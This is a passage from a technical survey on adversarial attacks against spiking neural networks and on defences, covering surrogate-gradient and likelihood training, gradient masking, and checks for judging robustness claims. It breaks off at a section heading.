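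Removing up to 70% of the weights did not reduce robustness. Training the conventional network on larger input perturbations helped much more. With a training perturbation budget of 8/255, the 90% sparse network reached 40.0% accuracy under attack, although its clean accuracy fell to 83.2%.

### Training against changes to spikes

All of these deep networks were trained against changes to pixels. Yu and colleagues' work is closer to the 2018 experiment because their attack changes the input spikes. They trained a deep convolutional network on DVS-Gesture against this attack, which moves spikes in time. To speed up training, the attack used during training works on a blurred version of the input and assigns spikes to exact time steps only at the end.

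The table shows accuracy when the attacker may move 4,000 spikes in both training and testing. For ordinary training, the accuracy under attack is calculated from the clean accuracy and the attack's success rate.

| Input | Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Ordinary | 95.1% | about 1% |
| Binary | Adversarial | 22.6% | 5.6% |
| Counts | Ordinary | 94.8% | about 31% |
| Counts | Adversarial | 72.2% | 51.4% |

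On binary inputs, the defence removed most of the clean accuracy and added almost no robustness. Yu and colleagues say the inner attack is so strong that it leaves the network too little to learn from. The attack budget is also larger than in 2018, since moving 4,000 spikes changes up to 8,000 entries, or 2.4% of the input, whereas ten flips changed 0.5%. The large gains on two digits therefore may not carry over to deep networks and larger budgets.

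### What the likelihood changes

The likelihood gives the defender an exact gradient for the parameters. In a single layer of GLM neurons with rate decoding, it also makes the exact min-max problem convex in the parameters, because the loss −L(x′, c) is convex for any fixed altered input x′ and the maximum of convex functions is convex. A defender who could always find the worst input would therefore not get stuck in a poor local minimum. The 2018 algorithm does not have this guarantee, because its attacker optimizes a different quantity.

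Finding the worst input remains hard because the log-likelihood is concave in the relaxed inputs. Its minimum is therefore at a corner of the allowed region, and the attacker may have to check a very large number of corners. Raising the likelihood of another class is easier because it means maximizing a concave function.

When the inner attack follows a surrogate gradient, training can reduce the loss by making that gradient misleading instead of making the network robust. The drop from 21.16% to 13.47% is consistent with this. The greedy attack evaluates the likelihood for every candidate, so a misleading gradient cannot reduce the training loss of a single-layer GLM network.

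However, an exact likelihood does not extend the defence to attacks not used in training. Training against attacks that flip ten input spikes gives little protection against an attacker who flips fifty, or who changes the image before the encoder samples spikes from it.

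## Hidden neurons and deep noisy networks

A single layer of GLM neurons adds up weighted input spikes, so it cannot learn some simple tasks, such as firing when exactly one of two inputs is active. Learning these tasks requires hidden neurons between the input and the output. The training data give the input spikes and the desired output spikes, but not when the hidden neurons should fire.

### Summing over every hidden spike pattern

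Let H stand for one complete pattern of hidden spikes. The likelihood of the output y is the total over all such patterns:

P(y | x) = Σ_H P(y, H | x)

Each term is easy to calculate because, once H is known, the hidden neurons are like any others, and the term is a product with one factor per neuron and time step. But the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons times the number of steps, as *Multi-Sample Online Learning for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) points out. Ten hidden neurons over eight steps have 2⁸⁰ patterns, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and a computer that added a billion terms per second would need 38 million years to sum over them.

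Short kernels help only in small networks. If every kernel lasts one step, the sum over hidden patterns can be computed one step at a time. Each step has 1,024 possible patterns with ten hidden neurons, but 2²⁵⁶ with 256.

In the smallest possible example, there is one hidden neuron and only one step matters, so the sum has two terms. The hidden neuron has a potential of 0 at that step, so it fires with probability 1/2. The output neuron has a potential of 3 if the hidden neuron fires and −1 if it does not, and the target is an output spike. The likelihood is ½ × 0.953 + ½ × 0.269 = 0.611, and its logarithm is −0.493.

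### A lower bound on the log-likelihood

Jang and colleagues avoid the sum by maximising a lower bound. For any probability distribution q over the hidden patterns,

log P(y | x) = log Σ_H q(H)·[P(y, H | x) / q(H)] ≥ Σ_H q(H)·log[P(y, H | x) / q(H)]

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal if q(H) is the probability of H given both the input and the target output. Calculating that probability requires P(y | x), the sum that was too large to compute.

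A more practical q is the network's own distribution of hidden spikes, which ignores the target. In a feed-forward network, P(y, H | x) is then q(H) times the probability of y given H. The factor q(H) cancels, and the bound becomes

B = Σ_H q(H)·log P(y | H)

B is the average log-likelihood of the target output over many runs of the network, each with its own random hidden spikes. A few runs, or even one, are enough to estimate it. In the example, B is ½ × (−0.049) + ½ × (−1.313) = −0.681, compared with the true log-likelihood of −0.493. They differ because q gives the hidden spike a probability of 0.5, whereas its probability given that the output neuron fired is 0.78.

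*Multi-Sample Online Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Generalized Expectation Maximization* (Jang, 2021) narrows the gap by combining several runs. With two runs, the training objective is the logarithm of their average likelihood. Its expected value in the example is −0.587, about halfway between B and the true log-likelihood. Each extra run requires another forward pass.

### One learning signal for all hidden neurons

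The trainer estimates the bound's gradient differently for output neurons and hidden neurons. For output neurons, it runs the network once, treats the sampled hidden spikes as known inputs, and multiplies each trace by y − g as before.

The weights of the hidden neurons affect B in another way, by changing the probability of each hidden pattern. Since ∇q = q·∇log q, the gradient is again an average over runs:

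∇B = Σ_H q(H)·log P(y | H)·∇log q(H)

For a weight of hidden neuron k, with zₖ(t) for the trace that the weight multiplies, the estimate from one run is

ℓ · Σₜ zₖ(t)·(Hₖ(t) − g(uₖ(t))), where ℓ = log P(y | H)

This is called the score-function estimate in statistics and also REINFORCE in machine learning. The sum measures how the neuron's actual spikes differed from its expected ones. The factor ℓ, the global learning signal, is the same number for every hidden neuron and measures how well the run's hidden spikes supported the target output. In Jang and colleagues' on-line version, a central processor collects the log-probabilities from the output neurons at each step and broadcasts a running average of their sum. The method suits specialised chips because no error has to travel backwards through the connections.

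The estimate is correct on average but varies a lot between runs. In the example, the true derivative of B with respect to the hidden potential is 0.316, but the estimate is −0.02 when the hidden neuron fires and 0.66 when it stays silent. The first has the wrong sign because a log-likelihood is never positive, so the update always makes whatever the neuron just did less likely, slightly after a good run and strongly after a bad one. The usual correction is to subtract a baseline from ℓ, typically the average of ℓ over earlier runs. With a baseline of −0.681, the estimate is 0.316 whether or not the neuron fires.

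A baseline cannot remove the noise that other neurons add. If 100 copies of this two-neuron network are trained with one shared signal, each hidden neuron's estimate also contains the random successes and failures of the other 99 copies. Even with a perfect baseline, the estimate's mean is still 0.316 but its standard deviation is 3.15, about ten times the mean. The estimate has the wrong sign in about 42% of runs, and averaging about 100 runs would reduce the noise to the size of the gradient.

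### How large these networks have been

The published networks are small. Jang and colleagues trained networks with one, two and five hidden neurons to predict the next value of a signal. Networks with more hidden neurons predicted better, provided they were trained for long enough.

Skatchkovsky and colleagues tested networks with up to 512 hidden neurons on MNIST-DVS, which contains event-camera recordings of moving handwritten digits. They compared training with the likelihood bound to DECOLLE, a surrogate-gradient method that computes errors separately in each layer. The table gives accuracy after 100,000 training examples.

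| Training | Hidden neurons | Length of time step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | 256 | 25 ms | 82.8% |
| Likelihood bound | 512 | 25 ms | 83.5% |
| DECOLLE | 256 | 25 ms | 65.8% |
| DECOLLE | 512 | 1 ms | 86.8% |
| DECOLLE, convolutional | 39,232 | 1 ms | 99.4% |

With 256 neurons and coarse time steps, the likelihood rule was clearly better. But doubling its hidden neurons added less than one percentage point to its accuracy, while the large convolutional network made almost no errors. Skatchkovsky and colleagues suggest that an error signal for each neuron can be more informative than a global one, which may explain why DECOLLE usually learned faster with large batches.

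An earlier likelihood rule did give each hidden neuron its own error. Gardner, Sporea and Grüning (2015), in *Encoding Spike Patterns in Multilayer Spiking Neural Networks*, passed the output errors back through the connection weights, as in an ordinary network. A random spike train has no derivative, so they differentiated its expected value and substituted the sampled spikes into the result. A network with ten hidden neurons learned to produce five output spikes at prescribed times. The rule updates a hidden neuron's weights in proportion to its actual spikes, so a silent neuron's weights never change. Gardner and colleagues therefore had to add a second rule that rescaled the weights whenever a neuron's firing rate left the range from 2 to 40 spikes per second.

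### The noise-driven learning rule

Ma and colleagues derived a rule that scales to deep networks and does not depend on the neuron having fired. As before, F(u − ϑ) is the firing probability of a noisy LIF neuron. The aim is to reduce J, the expected loss over all the random spikes in the network.

The derivation starts with one neuron at one time step and holds every other spike fixed. Let J₁ be the loss if this neuron fires and J₀ the loss if it stays silent. With only two possible states, the average is easy to write out:

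F(u − ϑ)·J₁ + (1 − F(u − ϑ))·J₀

Its derivative with respect to a weight w is

F′(u − ϑ) · ∂u/∂w · (J₁ − J₀)

This step involves no approximation and no sampling of the neuron's own spike, which is why the estimate varies less than the score-function one. But calculating J₁ − J₀ directly would mean running the network again with the spike flipped, for every neuron and every step. Ma and colleagues therefore replace the difference with a first-order approximation, the derivative of the loss with respect to the spike:

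J₁ − J₀ ≈ ∂J/∂y

Adding up the contributions of all neurons and steps gives the noise-driven learning rule:

∇J ≈ Σ ∂u/∂w · F′(u − ϑ) · ∂J/∂y

The first factor depends on the neuron's input, and the last is the error passed back from later layers. The middle factor, F′, is the probability density of the noise at the neuron's distance from the threshold. It is large when the noise often brings the neuron close to the threshold, because a small change in the potential then often changes whether the neuron fires. For a hidden neuron, the error ∂J/∂y passes back through the spikes of later layers, and the rule uses the noise density again at each layer. Training the whole network this way takes one forward pass with random spikes and one backward pass.

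### Where bias enters

The approximation of J₁ − J₀ is exact only if the loss is linear in each spike separately. In the example with one hidden neuron, the slope of the firing curve is 0.25 and the weight to the output neuron is 4. The rule gives 0.05 when the hidden neuron fires and 0.73 when it does not. Both estimates have the right sign, but their average is 0.39, while the true derivative of B is 0.316. More runs would not remove this difference of 0.07.

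Each later layer adds an error of the same kind. Suppose a spike raises the next neuron's potential from 0.5 to 1.0, with a threshold of 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation s = 0.3. The neuron's firing probability then rises by 0.45. The rule instead multiplies the change in potential by the noise density, which gives 0.66 if the spike occurred and 0.17 if it did not.

*Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) derives a rule of this form, the straight-through estimator, by approximating both the loss and F with straight lines. In Gygax and Zenke's derivation of a similar rule, each forward pass follows one random path through the tree of possible spike patterns. At each layer, they differentiate the expected output given the spikes that the previous layer produced. The product of these derivatives is biased too, because the layers depend on each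 other and the average of a product then generally differs from the product of the averages.

The bias did not prevent training in practice. Ma and colleagues trained networks as large as ResNet-19, a 19-layer convolutional design. On CIFAR-10, a smaller convolutional network with two time steps reached 93.9% accuracy with noise and 91.9% without. Adding noise increased training time from 183 to 194 minutes, mostly because drawing random spikes takes time. Ma and colleagues set s to 0.3 for most datasets and found that any value from 0.2 to 0.5 gave about the same accuracy. Much less noise makes F′ close to zero for nearly every neuron, which leaves too little information for training, while much more noise produces random spikes that obscure the signal.

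### A surrogate gradient assumes a noise level

The usual surrogate-gradient rule for a deterministic network has the same three factors, except that the surrogate replaces the noise density in the middle factor. Ma and colleagues therefore describe surrogate-gradient learning as a special case of their rule in which noise enters only in the backward pass.

Each common surrogate then corresponds to a type of noise. The slope of a sigmoid corresponds to logistic noise, and a bell curve to Gaussian noise. *Noisy group neurons with synchronous resetting for high-performance spiking neural networks* (2026) derives the rectangular surrogate from noise spread evenly between −*a* and *a*. Such noise cannot change the output of a neuron whose potential differs from the threshold by more than *a*, which explains the all-zero gradients Liang and colleagues encountered.

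Choosing the width of a surrogate means choosing the noise level s. The table shows the middle factor for a neuron at three distances from the threshold. Ma and colleagues used the widest curve as the surrogate for their deterministic networks.

| Middle factor | s | At the threshold | 0.5 away | 1 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.2 | 1.99 | 0.09 | 0.000007 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
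| Triangle, max(0, 1 − distance) | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gaussian surrogate | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The backward pass of the deterministic networks thus corresponded to more than twice as much noise as the noisy networks contained. The extra width helps because neurons one unit from the threshold still get a sizeable gradient, but it also has a drawback. In deep networks, according to *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), the slope of the surrogate affects how much the weights change and introduces noise into the gradient.

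Gygax and Zenke conclude that the surrogate for a noisy network should match the slope of the network's own firing curve. Matching a deterministic network, which has no noise, would require a surrogate of zero width, but training becomes unstable as the width approaches zero. Any usable width therefore departs from the real network. Gygax and Zenke built a small network of smooth neurons, for which the true gradient exists. When the backward pass used a curve four times less steep than the real one, the surrogate gradient had the opposite sign to the true gradient for one weight. They also added up surrogate gradients around a closed loop of parameter values. The total must be zero for a real gradient, but it was not, so the surrogate gradient is not the gradient of any loss function.

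### The attacker's gradient becomes an estimate

An attacker can use the same backward pass and carry it one step further, to the input. The derivative of the potential with respect to a pixel replaces the derivative with respect to a weight:

∇ₓJ ≈ Σ ∂u/∂x · F′(u − ϑ) · ∂J/∂y

The sum now runs over the neurons of the first layer, and ∂J/∂y contains the errors of all later layers. In a single layer of GLM neurons, the input gradient is exact and the same on every run. With hidden neurons, the later potentials and the errors both depend on the spikes drawn, so the gradient changes from run to run.

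A small extension of the earlier example shows how much this matters. A pixel connects with weight 1 to two hidden neurons, A and B, which both have a potential of 0. Neuron A excites the output neuron of the correct class and neuron B excites the output neuron of a wrong class, each with weight 4. Both output neurons have a bias of −1. The target is a spike from the correct neuron and silence from the wrong one. The table shows the estimated derivative of the target's log-likelihood with respect to the pixel's brightness for each of the four equally likely runs.

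| A | B | Estimated derivative | FGSM's change to the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Fires | −0.91 | Brighter |
| Fires | Silent | −0.22 | Brighter |
| Silent | Fires | −0.22 | Brighter |
| Silent | Silent | +0.46 | Darker |

The true derivative of the expected log-likelihood is −0.37, so brightening the pixel lowers the expected log-likelihood. In one run out of four, FGSM would darken the pixel instead, which helps the network. An attacker could average the gradient over several runs to get the sign right. The average would converge to −0.22 rather than −0.37, because averaging removes the variation between runs but not the bias. FGSM uses only the sign, which the bias doesn't change here, but in a deeper network the bias could reverse it.

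The greedy attack on input spikes is no longer exact either. With hidden neurons, it compares likelihoods estimated from a limited number of runs, and random variation in these estimates can easily be larger than the effect of a single spike. The attacker can reduce this variation by using the same random numbers for every candidate, so that two runs differ only where the altered spike has an effect. The upper limit on the attacker's gain also no longer holds, because summing the likelihood over hidden patterns means that the log-likelihood is no longer guaranteed to be concave in the input.

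## How to attack a network with thresholds or random firing

A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable at a given image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust there, because the search may have missed a change within the budget that would cause an error. When a network looks robust only because the attack's gradient is wrong or uninformative, researchers call this gradient masking. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) points out that many published defences were claimed to be secure until someone attacked them with a better gradient estimate.

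Spiking networks are prone to gradient masking for two reasons. In a deterministic network, the attack depends on the surrogate used in place of the threshold's derivative. In a network that fires at random, every run gives a different gradient, and the gradient from a single run can easily point in the wrong direction.

### The attacker's choice of surrogate

The surrogate affects only the backward pass, so an attacker can choose a different one from the defender's. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that an attacker can't tell from a finished network which surrogate was used in training, because the surrogate isn't used to compute the network's outputs.

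Xu and colleagues measured how much the choice of surrogate matters by running APGD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that each network had classified correctly, changing only the surrogate. The table gives success rates for changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, or about 8/255. Two of the networks are versions of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional design, and the third is SEW ResNet-18, an 18-layer design with shortcuts between layers.

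| Surrogate in the attack | VGG-16, trained with surrogates | VGG-16, converted | SEW ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6% | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| Gaussian | 90.6% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Triangle | 89.9% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 41.7% | 64.3% |
| Rectangle | 75.1% | 90.2% | 85.1% |
| Exponential | 19.6% | 21.8% | 85.9% |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 83.5% | 83.0% |

With the same weights, the same attack on the first network succeeds 95% of the time using the arctangent but only 17% of the time using the fast sigmoid. Testing with the fast sigmoid alone would therefore overstate the network's robustness.

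No surrogate works best against every network. The exponential one did badly against both VGG networks but was the strongest against two networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The surrogate used to train a network is not reliably the best one for attacking it either. Against a CIFAR-100 network trained with the *HIRE-SNN* method, attacks succeeded on 68.0% of images with the surrogate from that method's training rule, 95.9% with the triangle and 26.2% with the exponential.

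In training, by contrast, many different surrogates work about equally well. One likely reason is that training can adapt the weights to a roughly correct gradient, while an attacker cannot change the weights.

Xu and colleagues also built an attack that tries several surrogates at every step and keeps the one that raises the loss most. It was about three times as effective as APGD at fooling two adversarially trained spiking networks with the same image. Part of that gain comes from combining the gradients of both networks, so switching surrogates does not explain all of it.

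### Attacking through firing rates

A backward pass through every layer and time step multiplies many surrogate derivatives, and the product can vanish or explode. Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, avoid backpropagating through the time steps. They first shuffled the order of each neuron's spikes while keeping the number the same. The accuracy of an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%, so evidently almost all the information passed between its layers is in the spike counts.

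Their attack therefore differentiates firing rates instead of individual spikes. If neuron j feeds neuron i, with firing rates rⱼ and rᵢ, and Iᵢ is the average input to neuron i, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂rⱼ = ∂J/∂rᵢ · ∂rᵢ/∂Iᵢ · ∂Iᵢ/∂rⱼ

The last factor is a weight, and computing the middle one requires a curve that relates a neuron's input to its firing rate. An LIF neuron with a decay of 0.9 and a threshold of 1 never fires if its constant input is below 0.1, because the leak cancels the input before the potential reaches the threshold. If the input is 1 or more, the neuron fires at every step. In between, the rate rises in jumps, which again have no useful derivative. Bu and colleagues replace the curve with two straight lines, which for this neuron have a slope of 0.2 for inputs up to 0.1 and about 0.52 from 0.1 to 2. Extending the second line to 2 gives the attacker a gradient even for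 neurons that already fire at every step.

Against an undefended 17-layer network on CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 succeeded on 92.9% of images with the rate gradient and 84.2% with an ordinary surrogate gradient. With five steps of PGD, both gradients succeeded on more than 99.9%. Attacks with the rate gradient also undermined an earlier finding that leaky neurons are more robust than neurons without a leak. Bu and colleagues trained six spiking networks with different leaks, and rate-based FGSM fooled each one more often than ordinary FGSM fooled a comparable conventional network.

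### A surrogate that adapts to each neuron

The ranking is different on defended networks. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 100 iterations of APGD against an adversarially trained network. The attack succeeded on 63.9% of images with the rate gradient and on 75.4% with the surrogate gradient used in training. They suggest the rate gradient raises the loss quickly at first, which would have favored it in earlier comparisons that used ten iterations or fewer.

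Their own attack gives each neuron a surrogate of a suitable width. Let ψ be a surrogate scaled so that the area under it is 1, and let d be the distance between a neuron's potential and its threshold. They measure gradient vanishing by

V(d) = ∫ ψ(x) dx, from −d to d

V(d) is the share of the surrogate's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. It is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far away, where hardly any gradient is left. If the surrogate represents noise, V(d) is the probability that the noise is smaller in magnitude than d.

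A sharper surrogate resembles the real threshold more closely but vanishes sooner, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues look for the sharpest curve that keeps the average vanishing at or below a chosen level A. For the arctangent surrogate with sharpness κ,

ψ(x) = κ / (2·[1 + (πκx/2)²]) and V(d) = (2/π)·arctan(πκd/2)

V is concave in d, so its average over a fluctuating distance is never more than its value at the average distance. Setting that value to A gives the sharpness:

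κ = ω / (average distance), where ω = (2/π)·tan(πA/2)

With A = 0.87, ω is 3.07. A neuron that is typically 0.1 from its threshold gets a sharpness of about 31, and one that is typically 1 away gets about 3.1. If the second neuron used the sharper curve, its slope at a distance of 1 would be 0.007 instead of 0.063.

The distances change as the attack alters the image, so the attack keeps two running averages for every neuron, time step and image:

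M ← 0.9·M + 0.1·d

D ← 0.9·D + 0.1·|d − M|

κ = ω / (M + 1.5·D)

M estimates the average distance, and D estimates how much it fluctuates. Including D widens the surrogate for neurons whose distance varies a lot. The attack tries values of A from 0.82 to 0.90 and keeps the one that works best.

The other half of the method is a stabilised version of PGD. Ordinary PGD moves every pixel by the full step, even when the pixel's gradient is unreliable. The stabilised version accumulates recent gradients in m and their squares in v, then moves each pixel in proportion to m/√v, up to a maximum step. If a pixel's gradient changes sign at every iteration, its m is only a third as large as that of a pixel with an equally large gradient of constant sign, so it moves less.

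Wang, Zhao and colleagues attacked 19-layer networks that they had trained on CIFAR-10 to resist changes of up to 8/255. The table compares APGD, using the training surrogate, with the full adaptive attack. Both attacks used 100 iterations at 8/255. The accuracies are calculated from the published success rates, assuming these are percentages of the correctly classified images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success, APGD | Success, adaptive | Accuracy, APGD | Accuracy, adaptive |
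|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 78.7% | 75.4% | 88.4% | 19.4% | 9.1% |
| With the *SNN-RAT* penalty | 80.0% | 70.8% | 86.4% | 23.4% | 10.9% |
| With a penalty for dense gradients | 77.9% | 60.8% | 77.0% | 30.5% | 17.9% |
| TRADES | 81.1% | 66.3% | 79.6% | 27.3% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial, parallel neurons | 77.4% | 78.5% | 98.6% | 16.6% | 1.1% |

TRADES combines the loss on clean images with a penalty on how much an attack changes the output. Parallel neurons have no reset and learn a separate threshold for each time step.

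The stronger attack removes from two fifths to more than half of the remaining accuracy in the four LIF networks, and nearly all of it in the network with parallel neurons. Most of the improvement comes from choosing a better surrogate. On the first network, the stabilised PGD reached 75.1% success with the training surrogate, 84.0% with the best fixed arctangent and 88.4% with the adaptive one, so tuning a fixed surrogate accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The improved steps added nothing without a good gradient.

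Attack success was still rising slightly after 1,000 iterations, so even the lower accuracies in the table are upper limits on robust accuracy. The extra computation is modest. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report 15.4 seconds for 100 iterations on 256 images, compared with 11.3 seconds for the ordinary surrogate. They also conclude that the inner attack in adversarial training, typically five to ten steps of PGD with the training surrogate, is much too weak to approximate the worst case.

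### Real robustness or a blind attacker

Weak gradients can result from real robustness or from the surrogate used to compute them. When a neuron's potential is far from the threshold, a small change to the image is unlikely to alter its spikes. But the potential may also be outside the surrogate's range, so the attacker gets no gradient from the neuron even if a feasible change to the image could make it fire.

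The defence in *MPD-SGR* deliberately moves potentials out of that range by penalising the share that lie close enough to the threshold to receive a gradient. Without adversarial training, an 11-layer network with this penalty classified 20.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under seven-step PGD, compared with 0.9% for a network with the *SNN-RAT* weight penalty. The network passed five checks for gradient masking. For example, iterated attacks did more damage than one-step attacks, and white-box attacks did more than transferred ones.

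Random noise provides better evidence because it needs no gradient. On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise reduced the defended network's accuracy from 70.4% to 53.0%, and reduced the accuracy of the network with the weight penalty from 72.8% to 24.7%. The defence therefore does make the network less sensitive. But the 20.6% might not hold under an attack with a better-chosen surrogate, because a gradient that is only partly wrong can pass all five checks.

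Luu and Luu (2026) argue in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* that some networks are robust without any defence because many of their gradients are zero, up to 38% in some layers of an 18-layer network. Their undefended SEW ResNet-50 kept 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven steps of PGD, though its clean accuracy was only 73.3%. They trace many of the zeros to max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small region and so sends a gradient back to only one position. Replacing it with average pooling, which sends a gradient to every position, lowered accuracy under attack to 33.3% and raised clean accuracy to 75.3%.

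This result could mean that average pooling makes the network more sensitive, or that it gives the attacker more useful gradients for a network that was just as vulnerable with max pooling. Luu and Luu checked that the size of the gradients remained stable, but a gradient of normal size can still point in a poor direction for the attack. They used one surrogate and few iterations, and they acknowledge that masked gradients may have influenced the results. A better test would keep max pooling in the forward pass and compute the attack's gradients through average pooling. A sharp fall in accuracy would then show that poor gradients had weakened the original attack.

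Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, ran a similar test on a different type of network. Ordinary training sends errors backwards through the same weights that carry signals forwards. Brains and simple chips cannot easily do this, so local learning rules send errors through fixed random matrices instead. An attacker who computes the input gradient through these matrices gets a distorted gradient. FGSM did less damage as Lin and Sengupta replaced the true weights in the backward pass with random matrices in more layers.

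They then copied the locally trained weights into an identical network with an ordinary backward pass and computed the attack there. On two image datasets and one dataset of event-camera recordings, this attack did more damage than those using the random matrices or firing rates, so the networks' apparent advantage was largely an artefact of those weaker attacks.

Sparse gradients are harder to judge because there is no correct backward pass to compare them with. The adaptive attack suggests that they provide some real robustness. Penalizing dense gradients gave an 11-point lead over plain adversarial training under APGD, and about 9 points of that lead remained under the adaptive attack. But the penalized network's accuracy fell from 30.5% to 17.9%, so APGD had overstated the robustness of both networks.

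### Averaging over random runs

When neurons fire at random, the attacker wants to raise the loss on average over the network's random draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the gradient of that average by running the network n times on the same image:

∇E[J] ≈ (1/n)·Σᵢ ∇J(x; rᵢ)

Here rᵢ stands for all the random numbers in run i. The attacker then uses the average in FGSM, PGD or any other gradient attack.

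Suppose the gradient for one pixel has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across runs. Its average over n runs then has a standard deviation of 1/√n. If that average is Gaussian, its sign is correct with probability Φ(0.1·√n), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The last column of the table assumes that every pixel has this mean and standard deviation. It shows, to a first approximation, the expected increase in loss from FGSM as a share of the increase achieved by an attacker who knows every sign.

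| Runs averaged | Standard deviation | Sign is right | Share of the possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 54% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 57% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

An attack based on one run is little better than random noise, even if the network is highly vulnerable. A defence that adds noise to the neurons can therefore look effective because the attacker averaged too few runs.

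Many small PGD steps can partly replace averaging, because each step draws new noise. With one run per step and a step size of a third of the budget, the same pixel moves back and forth and on average ends up only 21% of the way to the most damaging value. With steps of one thirtieth of the budget, it gets 81% of the way, but this takes several hundred iterations. Increasing the number of iterations without reducing the step size would not help.

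Noise of this kind may explain why PGD, which should be the stronger attack, did worse than FGSM in one of Bu and colleagues' experiments. Against a network with rate-encoded input, five steps of PGD with an ordinary surrogate succeeded on 51.9% of images, while a single FGSM step succeeded on 55.0%. Running the network for twice as many time steps while computing the attack, which also averages out noise, raised the success rate of the rate-based FGSM from 58.0% to 60.5%.

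Averaging does not remove a surrogate's bias, so an attacker facing a deep noisy network also needs to try several surrogates. Averaging 100 runs at each of 100 iterations takes 10,000 backward passes per image for each surrogate.

### Checks to look for in a robustness claim

A reader can judge a reported accuracy under attack by how hard the evaluators tried to lower it.

- Several surrogates of different shapes and widths, where an image counts as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails.
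- For random networks, gradients averaged over more and more runs until accuracy stops falling. A result for a single number of runs does not show whether that number was enough.
- Enough iterations for accuracy to level off. Seven or ten steps of PGD are too few for a defended spiking network.
- An attack that uses no gradient. Schmolli and colleagues use Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. Such attacks are weak when they can query the network only a limited number of times, so a failure means little, but if one beats the gradient attack, the gradient is faulty.
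- Transfer attacks from similar networks. Adversarial images computed on a conventional ResNet fooled Xu and colleagues' surrogate-trained VGG-16 in 67% of cases, far more than the 17% of the white-box attack with the fast sigmoid. Images computed on vision transformers, which have a very different design, fooled it in at most 14%, so the source network matters.
- Accuracy that falls to zero as the budget grows, since an attacker with no limit could replace the image with one from another class. On CIFAR-100, raising the budget from 0.0062 to 0.031 increased the fast sigmoid's success against the surrogate-trained VGG-16 only from 17.8% to 19.7%, a clear sign of a broken attack. With the arctangent, success rose from 61.8% to 99.0%.
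- A stated rule for scoring random predictions. If a network classifies an attacked image correctly in 60% of runs, it has a 60% chance of passing a single-run test and a 98% chance of passing a majority vote over 101 runs. If all of ten runs have to be right, the chance is 0.6%.
- Fresh random draws for the final score. If an evaluator stops at the first error during a 100-step attack, even an unaltered image that the network gets right 95% of the time would count as a successful attack in 99.4% of cases.

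## Random firing compared with deterministic firing

The main argument for random firing as a defence is that it smooths out the jumps in a neuron's output that attackers exploit. Whether it does depends on how far the neuron's potential is from its firing threshold.

### Noise protects some neurons and exposes others

Suppose a neuron's potential lies at a distance d from the threshold, and the neuron adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s at every step. An attack then moves the potential towards the threshold by a small amount Δu. Wang and colleagues approximate the change in firing probability by

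ΔP ≈ (1/s)·φ(d/s)·Δu

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian. The factor in front of Δu is the noise density at distance d, which also appears in the noise-driven learning rule. It measures how sensitive the neuron is to a small shift.

| Distance from threshold | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
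| 1 | almost 0 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Raising s from 0.1 to 0.5 makes a neuron at distance 0.05 about four times less sensitive. The same change makes a neuron at distance 0.5 more sensitive, so it responds to an attack that could hardly influence it when s was 0.1.

Wang and colleagues derive the dividing line. The derivative of ΔP with respect to s is

Δu·φ(z)·(z² − 1)/s², where z = d/s

This is negative only when d is smaller than s, so more noise protects a neuron only if its potential is already within one standard deviation of the threshold.

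More noise makes neurons near the threshold less sensitive and neurons further away more sensitive, because the density has an area of 1 for any s and covers a wider range of distances as s grows. The effect on a whole layer therefore depends on how far its potentials are from the threshold. For example, a layer might have 10 neurons at 0.05 below the threshold and 90 at 0.5 below. If an attack raises every potential by 0.1, a deterministic layer fires 10 extra spikes, while a noisy layer with s = 0.5 fires 5.6 extra on average. If only one neuron is 0.05 below the threshold and 99 are 0.5 below, the same attack adds one spike in the deterministic layer and an average of 5.3 in the noisy layer.

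The noise that protects a neuron near the threshold also weakens its response to real differences between images, by the same factor as its response to an attack. Noise also causes errors when there is no attack. With s = 0.63, a neuron whose potential is 0.5 below the threshold still fires in 21% of steps.

### Noisy deep networks in 2023

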